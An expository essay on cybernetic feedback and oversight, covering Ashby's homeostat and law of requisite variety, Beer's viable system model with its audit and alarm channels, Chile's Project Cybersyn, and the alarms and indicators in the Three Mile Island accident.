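# Fast Alarms and Retrospective Audit in the Control of Autonomous Systems

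## Two kinds of feedback and Beer's model of a viable system

Feedback is the return of part of a system's output to its input, so that what the system has just done changes what it does next. Cybernetics, the science of control and communication that the American mathematician Norbert Wiener named in the 1940s, developed around this idea. A system whose parts act on their own, such as a factory, a power station or a fleet of driverless cars, needs two kinds of feedback: alarms that reach someone or something able to act while harm is still under way, and slower audits that directly examine what the parts are doing, find causes, and check that the alarms work. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, included both in his viable system model, which describes the functions any organisation or organism needs to survive.

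A domestic boiler has both kinds of feedback. In normal running, a thermostat lights the burner when the rooms are cool and shuts it off when they are warm. This is negative feedback, which Beer, in *Brain of the Firm* (second edition, 1981), describes as stabilising in principle, because a rise in output comes back as a cut in input. If the water in the boiler passes, say, 95°C, a separate switch on the boiler cuts off the gas, a red light comes on, and the burner stays off until someone presses a button. The red light is an alarm, a signal that reaches someone in time to limit harm. Cutting the gas, which leaves the house cold but keeps the boiler from bursting, is a fallback action, a simple step taken before anyone knows the cause.

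The next morning an engineer takes the cover off and carries out an audit, examining the machine itself instead of relying on the red light or the householder's account. She also carries out a root-cause analysis, which looks for the conditions that produced the event so that they can be changed to prevent a repeat. A common method, the "five whys" associated with the car maker Toyota, is to keep asking why until the answer is something worth changing. The water overheated because it had stopped moving; it stopped because the pump had seized; the pump seized because sludge had got into it; the sludge got in because the system had no filter; and it had no filter because the installer's checklist left it out. Correcting the checklist protects other houses as well as this one. A careful engineer also warms the cut-off switch to check that it still trips at 95°C, because a switch that never trips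 looks the same from the outside whether it works or not.

The switch does not register why the water got hot. Beer's glossary describes an industrial equivalent, a fail-safe device that can shut down a whole works when one critical variable passes its limit, "without knowing why it has happened". The cut-off is quick because it skips the diagnosis, which must still be done afterwards.

### Ashby's two loops

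The engineer alters the machine so that the thermostat can regulate the temperature again. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had worked out how a machine might alter itself in a similar way. In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) asked how a nervous system that works mechanically can learn to behave better. A kitten meeting its first fire may spit at it, sniff it or walk almost into it. Later the same kitten settles where the fire warms it without burning it. Nobody has rewired the kitten, so the change must come from within it.

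Ashby's answer was the ultrastable system, which has two loops. The fast loop runs between the animal and its surroundings and corrects ordinary disturbances, for example by moving the animal back when it gets too hot. The slow loop acts only when an essential variable strays too far from normal. Essential variables are quantities, such as body temperature, that must stay within limits for the animal to live. When one strays too far, some internal setting jumps to a new value, which changes the fast loop's behaviour. If the new behaviour also drives the variable out of bounds, the setting jumps again, and this repeats until a setting keeps the variable within its limits. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on Ashby, calls the slow loop secondary feedback and pairs the scheme with two kinds of disturbance: frequent small pushes on the variables, and occasional step changes in the conditions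 themselves.

Suppose a unit that can heat or cool a room changes the temperature each minute by *c* times *x*, where *x* is the number of degrees the room is above its target. With *c* = −0.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too warm is 2 degrees too warm after one minute, then 1, then 0.5. If an electrician swaps two wires and *c* becomes +0.5, each correction increases the error, and the same 4 degrees grow to 6, then 9, then 13.5. The fast loop alone would continue this way until something broke.

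A second loop could check the room every three minutes and, if the temperature is more than 10 degrees from the target, replace *c* with another value from a list. It finds the room 13.5 degrees off target and draws *c* = +0.1, and over the next three minutes the error grows to 14.9, 16.3 and 18.0 degrees. It then draws −0.2, and the error shrinks to 14.4, 11.5 and 9.2 degrees. This is within the limit, so the loop keeps −0.2 and the room drifts back to its target. The second loop has to be slower than the first. If it had checked every minute, it would have discarded −0.2 at 14.4 degrees, before the new setting had time to work.

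Ashby built a machine of this sort, the homeostat. It had four linked units, each with a pivoted magnet on top, and the magnets' angles were the variables to control. When a magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and a stepping switch moved to another set of connections, whose strengths Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. Twenty-five positions on each of four switches gave 390,625 combinations. In one run with a single unit, the operator reversed the wiring and the magnet swung away from the centre. The first new switch position happened to bring it back. After a second reversal, three positions failed before the fourth worked.

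Ashby then tried complications he had not thought of until the machine was finished. He tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, and the homeostat reached settings that were stable with the fibre in place. When the operator removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable. A setting that suits one set of conditions can fail when the conditions change, even if the change seems to remove a problem.

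Ashby's own comparison was with an automatic pilot whose ailerons, the wing surfaces that roll an aircraft, someone has connected in reverse. An ordinary automatic pilot would keep making a small roll larger to the end, whereas an ultrastable one would do so only until the roll passed a threshold and its settings began to change. That threshold, like the threshold of any alarm, needs a safety margin. Ashby noted that the slow loop must start before conditions reach the point at which the animal dies, or the change comes too late.

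The slow loop is a weaker guide to auditing because it tries settings blindly. A homeostat on a laboratory bench loses only time this way, but an aircraft rolling towards the ground may not get four tries. An audit examines the machine before the next setting is chosen, so that the choice is at least an informed guess.

### Requisite variety

Ashby's law of requisite variety gives the minimum number of responses a regulator needs. In cybernetics, variety is the number of distinguishable states a system can be in, and it serves as the measure of complexity. *The Viable System Model* (Beer, 1989) retraces the argument. The disturbance and the regulator's response together determine the outcome. Suppose that different disturbances that meet the same response always lead to different outcomes. If the regulator has only one response, there are then as many outcomes as disturbances. If it has two,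 it can at best halve the number of outcomes. In general, with *D* disturbances and *R* responses, the number of outcomes cannot fall below *D*/*R*.

Suppose a power supply runs 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 volts too high, and a regulator can subtract only certain fixed amounts.

| Amounts the regulator can subtract (volts) | Errors that remain | Disturbances it corrects fully |
|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 1 of 6 |
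| 0 or 3 | 0, 1 or 2 | 2 of 6 |
| 0, 2 or 4 | 0 or 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 | 0 | 6 of 6 |

With two responses, the regulator fails on four disturbances out of six, however well it chooses between them, and a better voltmeter would not help. Beer gives the example of psychiatry, where doctors have a vast vocabulary for describing illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so naming an illness more precisely does little to help them manage the patient. He had no patience with managers who asked for a simple control system that could not go wrong, and wrote that such controls "cannot go right".

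The proviso that different disturbances end differently is easy to overlook, but the law is weaker without it. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of systems theory, gives the example of a bacterium that copes with a complicated environment using only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. It adds that buffering also reduces variety, without any choice of response.

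The boiler's cut-off works for a related reason. Shutting off the gas leaves the boiler cold whether the pump has seized, a pipe has blocked or the thermostat has stuck, so one response covers many causes. An alarm can therefore work without a diagnosis as long as the machine has a safe state to stop in. Restoring the heating is harder because a seized pump and a stuck thermostat need different repairs. The law applies in full there, so whoever does the repair must be able to tell the causes apart and must have a remedy for each.

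### Systems 1 to 5

Beer treated management as a problem of variety. A head office cannot match the variety of everything its branches do. The branches must therefore handle most of it themselves, and the question is what the organisation needs on top of them. The viable system model, which took Beer some 30 years to develop, gives five functions, the branches included. Beer, in *The Viable System Model*, a recorded teaching session with the same title as his 1989 paper, used a school as one of his examples, and it serves well for all five:

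- **System 1** does the work the organisation exists to do. In a school this is the classes, each with a teacher in charge.
- **System 2** stops the units from getting in each other's way. Beer's example is the timetable, which keeps five hundred people from trying to get into one room. He had never met a teacher who felt victimised by it.
- **System 3** manages the whole school in the present. It shares out money, staff and rooms, and it can see savings that no single teacher can see, such as merging two half-empty classes.
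- **System 4** looks outward and ahead, at birth rates, new examinations and what other schools are doing.
- **System 5** settles what the school is for, and holds the balance between the present needs that System 3 presses and the future ones that System 4 presses.

The five systems are functions rather than departments, so one head teacher in a small school may take part in Systems 3, 4 and 5. The model also repeats at every scale, since each unit of System 1 is a viable system with five functions of its own, and the school is one unit of a larger education system. Alarms and audits therefore have a place at every level, and a signal that is an emergency in one classroom may be routine for the school.

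Beer held that the senior functions should restrict the units only as much as the whole needs to keep its identity, and should leave each decision to the most junior level that has the information to make it. The audit channel has to work within these limits.

### The audit channel and the alarm channel

System 3 gets most of its information from reports, which have to leave things out. Nine machines running at 60°C and one at 110°C have an average temperature of 65°C, and a manager who sees only the average has no reason to worry. In *The Viable System Model*, a doctoral thesis that tried out the model in three companies, Beckford (1993) takes up Beer's question of what happens if totals and averages filter out what management most needs to know. Sending everything upwards would not solve the problem, because System 3 lacks the variety to absorb it.

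Beer's answer is System 3*, or "three star". In his 1985 handbook, *Diagnosing the System for Organizations*, Beer defines it as sporadic, high-variety "intervention in actual operations", with audit as a typical case. High variety means that the inspector notices not only that the machine is at 110°C but also its noise, its smell and the rag stuffed into the vent. She can take in that much detail because she looks at a few places for a short time. She inspects the operations themselves because the people who write the reports decide what to leave out.

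The visits are sporadic partly to keep the cost down and partly because people adapt to a schedule. Beer's example, which Beckford repeats, is the Allied prisoners in wartime Germany who dug their escape tunnels between regular patrols. Sporadic visits also help preserve the units' autonomy. In Beer's view, poor managers respond to missing information by interrogating everybody about everything, whereas System 3* lets managers see detail without taking over, and it acts with the agreement of the people under inspection. The channel can still be abused. Beckford argues that an autocratic management survives only by suppressing local variety through its commands and audits, and that the policing this requires makes the management inefficient.

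Beer's use of "audit" covers more than inquiry after an event. In his teaching session, he places Systems 1, 2 and 3, including audits, in the "inside and now" and says that all their loops ought to run in real time, though they never do. A System 3* inspector may visit when nothing has gone wrong. A root-cause analysis also looks directly at operations, but it starts from a known event, and outsiders often carry it out. Both kinds of examination fit within the audit channel, the route by which an overseer examines operations directly and in detail.

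The alarm channel in Beer's model carries algedonic signals, named from the Greek words for pain and pleasure. These signals bypass the normal levels of management when something threatens or greatly benefits the whole system. They convey urgency without an explanation.

Beckford reports two examples Beer gave of an alarm, an informal one in which someone phones the boss because the roof has collapsed, and a formal one, the four-minute warning of a missile attack. On most days System 5 receives only a steady signal that things are satisfactory, which could dull its attention. A filter on the line between System 1 and System 3 picks out the few messages that should go straight to the top. If the filter lets through too many trivial messages, System 5 soon stops responding to them, but if it is too strict, it blocks warnings of real emergencies.

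Beer's term and the everyday one also overlap only partly here. His glossary uses "algedonic" for any regulation that works without explanation, including training by reward and punishment and the automatic shutdown of a plant. The boiler switch is algedonic in that broad sense, although no senior person hears about it. The definition also doesn't specify a speed. Skipping the middle levels saves time, but the final recipient can still leave a message unread, which is why Beer's team in Chile in the early 1970s added an escalation clock, a time limit after which an unresolved warning passes to the next level up.

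### Is the model more than an analogy?

Some engineers now arrange AI agents by Beer's five functions, so it matters whether his model is a finding about organisations or only an analogy. Beer presented it in 1972 in the vocabulary of the nervous system, and some readers concluded that it was an analogy between a brain and a firm. Beckford, drawing on the systems theorists Flood and Carson, lists eight criticisms of the model, starting with "misplaced mechanical and biological analogy". Analogies hold in some respects and fail in others, and it is hard to know in advance which. Unlike the organs of a body, for example, a firm's employees can resign. The model is also hard to test, because analysts have so much freedom in deciding what counts as System 4.

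Beer replied in 1989 that the model was more than an analogy. He granted that such comparisons start as similes, but argued that they become scientific when someone writes a rigorous description of each system. Each description is a homomorphism, a mapping that merges many details into one while preserving the relations between them. If *f* is the mapping, then *f*(*a* + *b*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*), which means that adding two things and then mapping the result gives the same answer as mapping them first and then adding. A factory that calculates its costs as if its three shifts were identical is using a homomorphism that keeps the total but permanently loses the differences between the shifts.

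If the two descriptions then match element for element, they are isomorphic, and they share a general model. For example, the same law describes Newton's apple and the weights Galileo supposedly dropped at Pisa, so the apple is not a metaphor for the weights. Beer held that a brain and a firm are likewise two instances of a viable system. He accepted that no one can prove a model and that it should be judged by whether it could be shown false. Using what he called the yo-yo technique, he took one new system after another through the stages from simile to isomorphism to see whether the pattern held. He reported that it did, and that a colleague, Richard Foss, had found it in the cell and the honeybee colony.

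The reply does refute the idea that things made of different materials cannot share a scientific model. Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes a heavy wheel, driven through a spring and dipping into a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. Both obey the equation *a* d²*z*/d*t*² + *b* d*z*/d*t* + *c z* = *w*, where *w* is the input and *z* is the output. Once the components are matched, any sequence of inputs produces the same outputs from either machine. Ashby cautioned, however, that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range.

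Beer's paper supports its comparison of the brain and the firm with the theory of mappings, a diagram and a long list of applications, but it sets out no test that the model might have failed. Beer says almost no one was willing to study an earlier version in set theory, which mapped the brain on to a company making steel rods. In practice, an analyst visits an organisation and decides which of its activities to call System 1, System 2 and so on, which is very different from feeding the same inputs into two machines.

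Several of Beer's own remarks make the problem worse. He repeats Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone interested only in its extension in space and time. Any system maps on to any other under some transformation, so finding a mapping shows very little. He calls the choice of five systems arbitrary because it came from the way he set up the question. His handbook says that the model has no "correct" interpretation, only more or less useful ones, though it allows that some may be wrong. When a student asked where System 4 would be at the level of a group of machines, Beer answered that in a Lancashire weaving shed it was the boss, who took a bath once a month and had a good idea. If System 4 can be identified this loosely, few organisations will lack one.

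The record of applications cannot supply the missing test of the model. Beer himself said that nobody had kept a systematic archive of them, and he did not claim that all his consulting jobs had brought about great changes. Beckford defends the model on the grounds that Beer later derived it from cybernetic principles, without the biology, and that the analogy is useful for thinking anyway. Both points seem fair, but neither tests the model.

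Beer's reply therefore defends his method but does not establish his conclusion that these five functions are necessary and sufficient for survival. The claims about alarms and audits are narrower and could hold even if parts of the model are wrong. An average can hide one overheating machine as a matter of arithmetic. Records of actual failures can show whether warnings are lost on their way up through the levels of an organisation, and whether inspectors on the spot find what the reports omit.

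## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971–73

In Chile, Beer got the chance to build an alarm channel for much of a national economy. Salvador Allende, a socialist, became president in November 1970, and by the end of 1971 his government had taken over the country's largest mines and 68 other companies. CORFO, the state development corporation, was responsible for managing them. Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer and one of CORFO's senior managers, wrote to Beer in July 1971 to ask how cybernetics might help. Beer flew to Santiago that November, drew up a plan in eight days and took it to Allende, who approved it.

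*Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina, 2014; first published in English in 2006) describes the four parts of what became Project Cybersyn. Cybernet was a network of telex machines, which sent typed messages between the enterprises and Santiago. Cyberstride was a set of computer programs that searched the enterprises' figures for signs of trouble. Checo was a simulation of the economy that never got past the experimental stage. The fourth part was an operations room with screens for senior officials. The alarm depended on Cybernet and Cyberstride. Money was short, but the national telecommunications company had 400 unused telex machines in storage, according to *Project Cybersyn*, an extract from Medina's 2011 book *Cybernetic Revolutionaries*. The project had time on a single mainframe computer.

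Beer's example of misusing such a system was sending the economics minister in Santiago the daily output of a limestone crusher in Arica, in the far north. Someone did need to know when a crusher was failing, so the example is useful for tracing how the design worked.

### From the crusher to a ratio

To decide what to measure, teams of operational researchers, who apply mathematics to practical decisions, first visited each plant, drew a flow chart of its operations and chose about five critical variables. One could be the share of workers absent that day, which the team took as a sign of social unease. In a cement plant, the crusher is a natural thing to measure, since the kiln needs the stone it produces.

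Beer compared three quantities for each variable. Actuality is what the crusher produces today. Capability is what it could produce today with its existing equipment and constraints, and potentiality is what it could produce if the managers invested in it and removed the constraints. Suppose these are 450, 500 and 600 tonnes a day. Actuality divided by capability is 0.90, which Beer called productivity. Capability divided by potentiality is 0.83, and actuality divided by potentiality is 0.75. Productivity measures how well the plant is using what it has, so it is the ratio to watch from day to day.

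The plant sends its figure by telex once a day, and staff at ECOM, the national computing centre, run it through Cyberstride. A two-digit number such as 90 leaves out nearly everything about the crusher. Beer wanted this reduction in variety because it allowed one program to handle every industry from textiles to cement. The program first checks whether the new figure plausibly belongs with a sample of about sixty earlier ones. If a clerk enters 9 instead of 90, the figure should fail that test.

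### The Harrison–Stevens filter

The next task is to decide whether a plausible figure means anything. Beer had done this by hand in British steelworks around 1950, using control charts that showed when a point fell outside the usual range. For Chile he hired consultants from Arthur Andersen in London. He and the consultants had just agreed on the mathematics when one of them, Alan Dunsmuir, telephoned him about a new paper, *A Bayesian Approach to Short-Term Forecasting* (1971) by Harrison and Stevens. Beer studied it overnight, and the next day they replaced their method with the one in the paper.

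The filter compares four explanations for each new figure. The first is no change, only ordinary day-to-day scatter. The second is a transient, such as the loss of one day's output to a power cut. The third is a change in slope, as when the crusher's jaws start to wear and output falls further every day. The fourth is a step, a sudden, lasting drop, as when one of two motors burns out.

The filter updates the probabilities using Bayes' rule. It multiplies each explanation's probability by how well that explanation predicted the new figure, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the crusher's index is normally 90, with a standard deviation of 3, and one day it is 81. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that any real change is a fall of 9 points. The transient, the slope and the step then all predict exactly 81, while "no change" predicts 90, three standard deviations away. On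 a bell curve, a figure that far from the centre is only 0.011 times as likely as one at the centre. If "no change" started at 90%, its value becomes 0.90 × 0.011, or 0.01. The other three keep their starting values of 0.06, 0.02 and 0.02. Dividing each value by the total, 0.11, gives the second column of figures below.

| Explanation | Probability at the start | After an index of 81 | After 81 again the next day |
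|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90% | 9% | 0.5% |
| Transient | 6% | 55% | 3% |
| Change of slope | 2% | 18% | 1% |
| Step | 2% | 18% | 95% |

After one day, the filter's output indicates that something has probably happened, but a transient is still the most likely explanation. The explanations predict different values for the second day: 90 if nothing has changed or a transient has passed, 72 if the decline is continuing, and 81 if there was a step. A second reading of 81 therefore shows that the change is a step. If the index had returned to 90, the probability of a transient would have risen to 85%, and nobody would have needed a warning.

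The full method allows for changes of any size and for a new change on any day. It also gives fresh figures more weight when a change looks likely, so that its forecast moves quickly to the new level. Beer found this rise in sensitivity especially attractive, but it creates a problem for an alarm, because once the forecast has moved to 81, further days at 81 no longer look unusual. Checking whether the crusher has recovered therefore requires a separate record of where the index ought to be.

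The filter also took a lot of work to set up, because each series of figures had to be tuned separately. In May 1972 the team needed a week to handle eight series, partly because it lacked computer time. By July the team was routinely processing thirty.

### The escalation clock

When the filter finds a significant change, the design has the following steps:

1. The program sends a warning to the manager responsible for the crusher, and to nobody else.
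2. It sets a permitted delay, based on how fast the plant could possibly react and how important the indicator is, and starts a clock.
3. It checks the figures that come in for an improvement. If it finds one in time, the matter ends there.
4. If the time runs out first, it sends an algedonic signal to the next level of management, and tells the plant manager that it has done so.

The next level then had a limited time to respond. A signal could pass from the plant to the enterprise, the sector, the *rama* (branch of industry), and finally the minister. Beer thought it would be a disgrace if a signal ever reached the minister, because four levels of management would have failed.

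In Beer's account, the first alert was an ordinary message to the person running the machine. This warning of incipient change stayed within the enterprise and became algedonic only when it moved up a level after a local failure. Medina's history blurs this distinction by calling the first alert "algedonic" as well. The escalation was automatic because a manager might be "too cocksure, or too lazy, or too corrupt" to ask for help.

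Beer recognised that a badly chosen delay length could make the system oppressive. He wanted the visiting researchers to settle the recovery time for each index with the agreement of the plant's workers' committee. He thought people would accept automatic reports of their difficulties if they controlled the settings.

Their choice would have had limits. Suppose the kiln needs 450 tonnes of stone a day and the damaged crusher delivers 405. A reserve of 450 tonnes covers the daily shortfall of 45 tonnes for ten days. The filter takes two days to recognise the step, and the enterprise needs five days to bring a spare motor from another plant. That leaves the plant at most three days to solve the problem alone. A longer delay would give the manager more freedom, but help would arrive after the kiln had stopped.

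### How late data can reinforce an error

Beer wanted daily figures because he thought that late ones could be worse than useless. If a government uses old figures to correct a swing in the economy, the correction may arrive after the swing has reversed and push the economy further in its new direction.

Suppose an industry's output follows a yearly cycle, 10% above target in March and 10% below it in September, and the government tries to cancel half of any deviation it sees. With current figures, it restrains output by 5 points in March and stimulates it by 5 in September, which leaves a swing of 5% either way. With figures six months old, it responds to September's slump in March and stimulates output, pushing it to 15% above target. In September it responds to March's boom and restrains output, which falls to 15% below. The delay makes the swing three times as large, even though the rule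 and the size of the interventions are the same.

Six months is half of this cycle, so the correction is 180 degrees out of phase. Real figures would also include the effects of the government's earlier corrections, which would make the result even worse, with the swing settling at 20%.

The example uses the worst possible delay. In a four-year cycle, a six-month delay is a lag of only 45 degrees, and the same policy would still reduce a swing of 10% to about 7%. The effect depends on the delay as a share of the cycle, and gentle corrections start to enlarge the swing when the delay reaches roughly a quarter of the cycle. By Medina's account, Chile's earlier economic statistics took about six months to collect, so Beer had reason to worry about anything that rose and fell within a year or two. But his argument applies only to corrections based on a changing quantity. A lasting fault, such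 as a crusher motor with no overload protection, is still worth fixing when an engineer finds it after six months.

### The system in use

Cybersyn's daily figures were not analyzed daily. Enterprises sent data once a day at best, and staff grew frustrated at having to remind managers to send it. The data then had to wait for time on an IBM mainframe, and when the wait exceeded 48 hours, the team moved to a less busy Burroughs machine. A temporary version of Cyberstride arrived from London in March 1972. The permanent version was due by the end of August but did not produce its first printout until 11 November.

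In the crusher example, a two-day delay in processing the figures would have made the plant's time limit useless. The warning reaches the manager at the end of day four instead of day two. The enterprise still needs five days to bring the motor before the stone runs out on day ten, so the plant has one day to fix the crusher. At the end of that day, the program has only processed figures up to day three, before the manager knew of the problem, so it has to escalate even if he fixed the crusher within an hour.

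The team does not seem to have run the clock as Beer described it. *Project Cybersyn* (2022), a set of online notes on Medina's book, quotes her finding that staff alerted the enterprise, CORFO's central telex room and the project's director, Raúl Espejo, "all at the same time". Isaquino Benadof, who managed the Cyberstride work at ECOM, recalled differently in an interview with Medina. He said his office processed the figures each afternoon and sent the results to CORFO without notifying the enterprise managers. Practice may have varied over time. In both accounts, the central office received the news at once, so no later escalation was needed.

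Estimates of how much of the economy took part also differ. Beer put it at about 70% of the "socio-industrial economy" by the autumn of 1972, with some 400 enterprises. Medina gives 26.7% of the nationalised industries by May 1973, or just over a hundred. Since 26.7% of 400 is 107, Beer may have counted all the enterprises with telex links and Medina only those whose indicators were in the program. That would fit with how slow it was to model each plant and tune each series.

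The telex network proved useful during a strike in October 1972, when an association of some 40,000 truck owners tried to halt the economy. Flores set up an emergency centre where officials used about 2,000 telex messages a day to track which roads were open and where fuel and materials were running out. An energy official at CORFO recalled that the network let the government coordinate the 200 trucks it still had.

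The network worked as an alarm channel because urgent news reached people who could send a truck. It did this without the filter, the ratios or the clock. People at one end wrote down what they needed, and people at the other end read it and could ask questions. According to the online notes, telegrams would have done as well, and the strike ended through a political compromise in which Allende brought generals into his cabinet. The network seems to have given the government time and a better bargaining position, which is a real achievement, but we can learn little about Cyberstride from it.

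After the strike, CORFO used the network to compile a daily report on production, transport and bottlenecks, which a messenger took to the presidential palace. Its figures were some days old, which was too late to save a kiln but far better than six-month-old figures for deciding which industries needed attention.

### The missing audit

These alarms work only if the reported numbers are true. If the crusher's manager keeps sending 90 while the machine produces 81, the figure passes the plausibility test, the filter finds no change and no clock starts. Someone has to check the machine itself, and Beer's model assigns this to System 3*, the sporadic inspection of actual operations.

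The operational research teams came closest to auditing the plants' figures. They visited the plants, talked to managers and workers, and saw how the machines fitted together. A team that spent time in the cement works would surely have noticed a crusher with one dead motor. But the teams were there to build the alarm, and their task ended once they had chosen the indicators and agreed the recovery times. Neither Beer's nor Medina's account suggests that they returned unannounced to check the telexed figures against the stone at the plant.

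The visits had weaknesses even as preparation. Beer had told the teams to explain the flow chart to the people in the plant, and to build it and agree the measures with them. He admitted that the teams did not always do this in the intended spirit, and that some professionals condescended to workers. A team that does not listen to the crusher's operator may well choose the wrong five variables, and the alarm would then miss faults even if everyone reported honestly.

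The government had also replaced the previous owner's manager in many of the nationalised plants with its own appointee, the *interventor*. Some interventors were able and committed, some were unqualified and a few were corrupt. An interventor saw operations directly, but he answered for the plant's results, so his reports were among those an audit should check. Medina maps CORFO on to Beer's five systems with the telex network and data processing as System 2 and no office as System 3*.

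The design even made a later audit harder. Beer wanted to avoid a vast bureaucracy, so he intended the program to discard its data once it had extracted the warnings. He was proud that the data collection had "nothing retrospective or historical" about it. For the time being, the team did store data to compare with the government's economic plan. If the team had discarded the data as Beer intended, an inspector who found 405 tonnes on the weighbridge records would have had no past telexes to compare with them, and nobody could have counted how often the filter had missed a real fault. According to the online notes on Medina's book, she never mentions falsified figures, perhaps because the problem occurred to nobody at the time. Managers had little reason to cheat because so few decisions depended on Cyberstride, but they would have had more reason if the system had succeeded.

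### The dispute over autonomy

Allende had asked for a decentralised, anti-bureaucratic system that involved the workers, and Beer believed that the clock met this request. A manager who repaired the crusher within the agreed time would never have to explain it to anyone in Santiago. Each level of management would get Cyberstride reports only on its own indicators, and the level above would receive combined figures whose composition both levels had agreed on. This gives a plant considerably more freedom than it would have if head office demanded every number every day.

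Critics argued that Beer's model was a means of control. Thomas (2006) collects their arguments in *Is the Viable System Model of Organization Inimical to the Concept of Human Freedom?* and defends Beer against them. John Adams, reviewing a lecture that Beer gave on Chile in 1973, called the model "a fully elaborated and computerized model of a tyranny", since it would work as well for a master and his slave as for a minister and a worker. Peter Checkland objected that Beer's units have only as much freedom as the cohesion of the whole allows, and that the model treats the whole as having a single definition. Werner Ulrich objected that the model deals with how a system keeps itself stable but leaves out who chooses its purpose. The crusher's crew may decide how to get the index back to 90, but not whether the plant should be pursuing output at all. Ulrich thought the tool was closer to "managerial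 fascism" than to the democratic socialism it was supposed to serve.

Thomas replies that the critics never clearly define freedom and ignore several senses of the word that Beer's writings discuss. He also applies a test from the philosopher Karl Popper to Allende's government and concludes that it was not hostile to democracy. The first point is fair to Beer, whose stated rule was that senior management should intervene only as far as cohesion requires. The second concerns only the people who controlled the system in 1972. Another critic, Patrick Rivett, had asked "Who controls the controller?", and we cannot answer that question for later governments by judging Allende's. A military coup overthrew Allende on 11 September 1973, ending both his government and the project.

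Ulrich's objection is right about Cyberstride, though it applies to any production target, including one written on a blackboard. Beer addressed the question of purpose with a separate scheme, in which members of the public would turn a knob to show how content they were while a politician spoke on television. A meter in the studio would show the sum of their answers, giving the government an algedonic signal from the people. His son built a prototype with ten of these meters, but it never got past experiments. The system Chile used reported the plants' failures to the government and had no equivalent in the other direction.

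The record supports the critics on the narrower question of whether the clock protected the enterprises. Telling everyone at once about everything removed the manager's head start even where waiting was safe. Immediate notice to the centre does get help moving sooner, and a three-day delay would be unacceptable for a leak of poisonous gas, but Beer's rule already covered such cases because the permitted delay could be close to zero for an urgent indicator.

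The cause was partly the equipment. Beer imagined an enterprise running the programs on its own computer and sending up only the agreed summaries and any signals that persisted past the time limit. But Chile could give the project only one mainframe, in a government computing centre, so state staff saw every warning first. A manager had time to fix a problem before it was reported higher up only if those staff kept quiet. As Medina points out, one of the telex staff could have walked down the hall and reported it.

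## The Three Mile Island reactor accident, 1979

Three Mile Island is a nuclear power station on a river island near Harrisburg, Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, about half the core of its second reactor, TMI-2, melted. The containment building held and little radioactivity escaped, but the accident remains the worst at an American commercial nuclear power station. Unlike Cybersyn's staff, who had waited days for their figures, the operators of TMI-2 received theirs within seconds. Yet for more than two hours they did not realise that cooling water was leaving the reactor through an open valve.

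### The automatic protection

Pumps pushed water (the coolant) through the core, where it picked up heat. The coolant then flowed through two steam generators, where it heated a separate supply of water, the feedwater. The feedwater boiled, and its steam drove a turbine. The coolant had to stay liquid at around 300°C, so the plant kept it at a pressure of about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi). A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with a cushion of steam on top, maintained this pressure.

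Four automatic devices were involved in the accident. If the pressure rose too far, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened to let steam out. If it kept rising, control rods dropped into the core and stopped the nuclear reaction. If the feedwater pumps failed, emergency pumps took over. If the pressure fell too low, high-pressure injection pumps poured about 1,000 gallons of water a minute into the reactor.

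All four act without a diagnosis, like the cut-off on a domestic boiler. But a boiler cools once the gas is off, whereas the radioactive material in a reactor core keeps giving off heat after the reaction stops, at first about 6% of full output, or some 160 megawatts at TMI-2. The fallback action therefore had to keep the core covered with water as well as stop the reaction.

### From the first pump to the block valve

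The accident began just after four in the morning with the reactor at 97% power.

| Time from the start | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The feedwater pumps stop. The turbine shuts down two seconds later. |
| 8 seconds | The coolant has heated up and expanded, and the relief valve has opened. The control rods drop. |
| 13 seconds | The pressure is low enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open. |
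| 2 minutes | The injection pumps start automatically. |
| 4½ minutes | An operator stops one injection pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute. |
| 5½ minutes | The coolant starts to boil. |
| 8 minutes | An operator finds two closed valves blocking the emergency feedwater and opens them. |
| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | The main coolant pumps shake violently because they are pumping steam as well as water. Operators turn them off. |
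| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close the block valve, a backup behind the relief valve. |
| 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators turn full injection back on, but only for 18 minutes. |

A light in the control room showed whether the relief valve was receiving the electric power that opened it. The power went off when it should have, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but the light did not show the valve's position. Beer wanted inspectors to look at operations directly because reports leave things out, as this indicator did.

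The operators cut the injection because they had been trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely. Without its cushion of steam, the pressure is hard to control and the pipes may be damaged. They had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so they judged it by the level in the pressurizer. That usually works, but this leak was at the top of the pressurizer. Water flowed up towards the hole, and steam forming in the reactor pushed more water the same way, so the level in the pressurizer rose while the reactor was losing water.

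The pressure and temperature gauges together would have shown that the coolant was starting to boil. At 2,155 psi water boils at about 342°C, so coolant at 305°C is about 37 degrees short of boiling. At 1,300 psi water boils at about 304°C, so the same coolant starts to boil without getting any hotter. Both readings were available in the control room, but no instrument calculated the difference between the coolant's temperature and its boiling point.

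In the first 100 minutes about 32,000 gallons escaped, more than a third of the coolant. Accounts differ on whether closing the block valve was first suggested by the manufacturer's site representative, who asked about the valve in a telephone call, or by a supervisor arriving for the next shift. One operator also testified that they closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. Neither of the two people who may have suggested it had spent two hours believing that the relief valve was shut.

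### More than a hundred alarms

President Carter appointed a twelve-member commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College, to investigate the accident. According to its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), more than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the operators could not suppress the unimportant ones. Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, said he would have liked to throw the alarm panel away. Burns and Roe, the engineering firm that designed the control room, had recognised the danger of too many alarms but never resolved it. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel.

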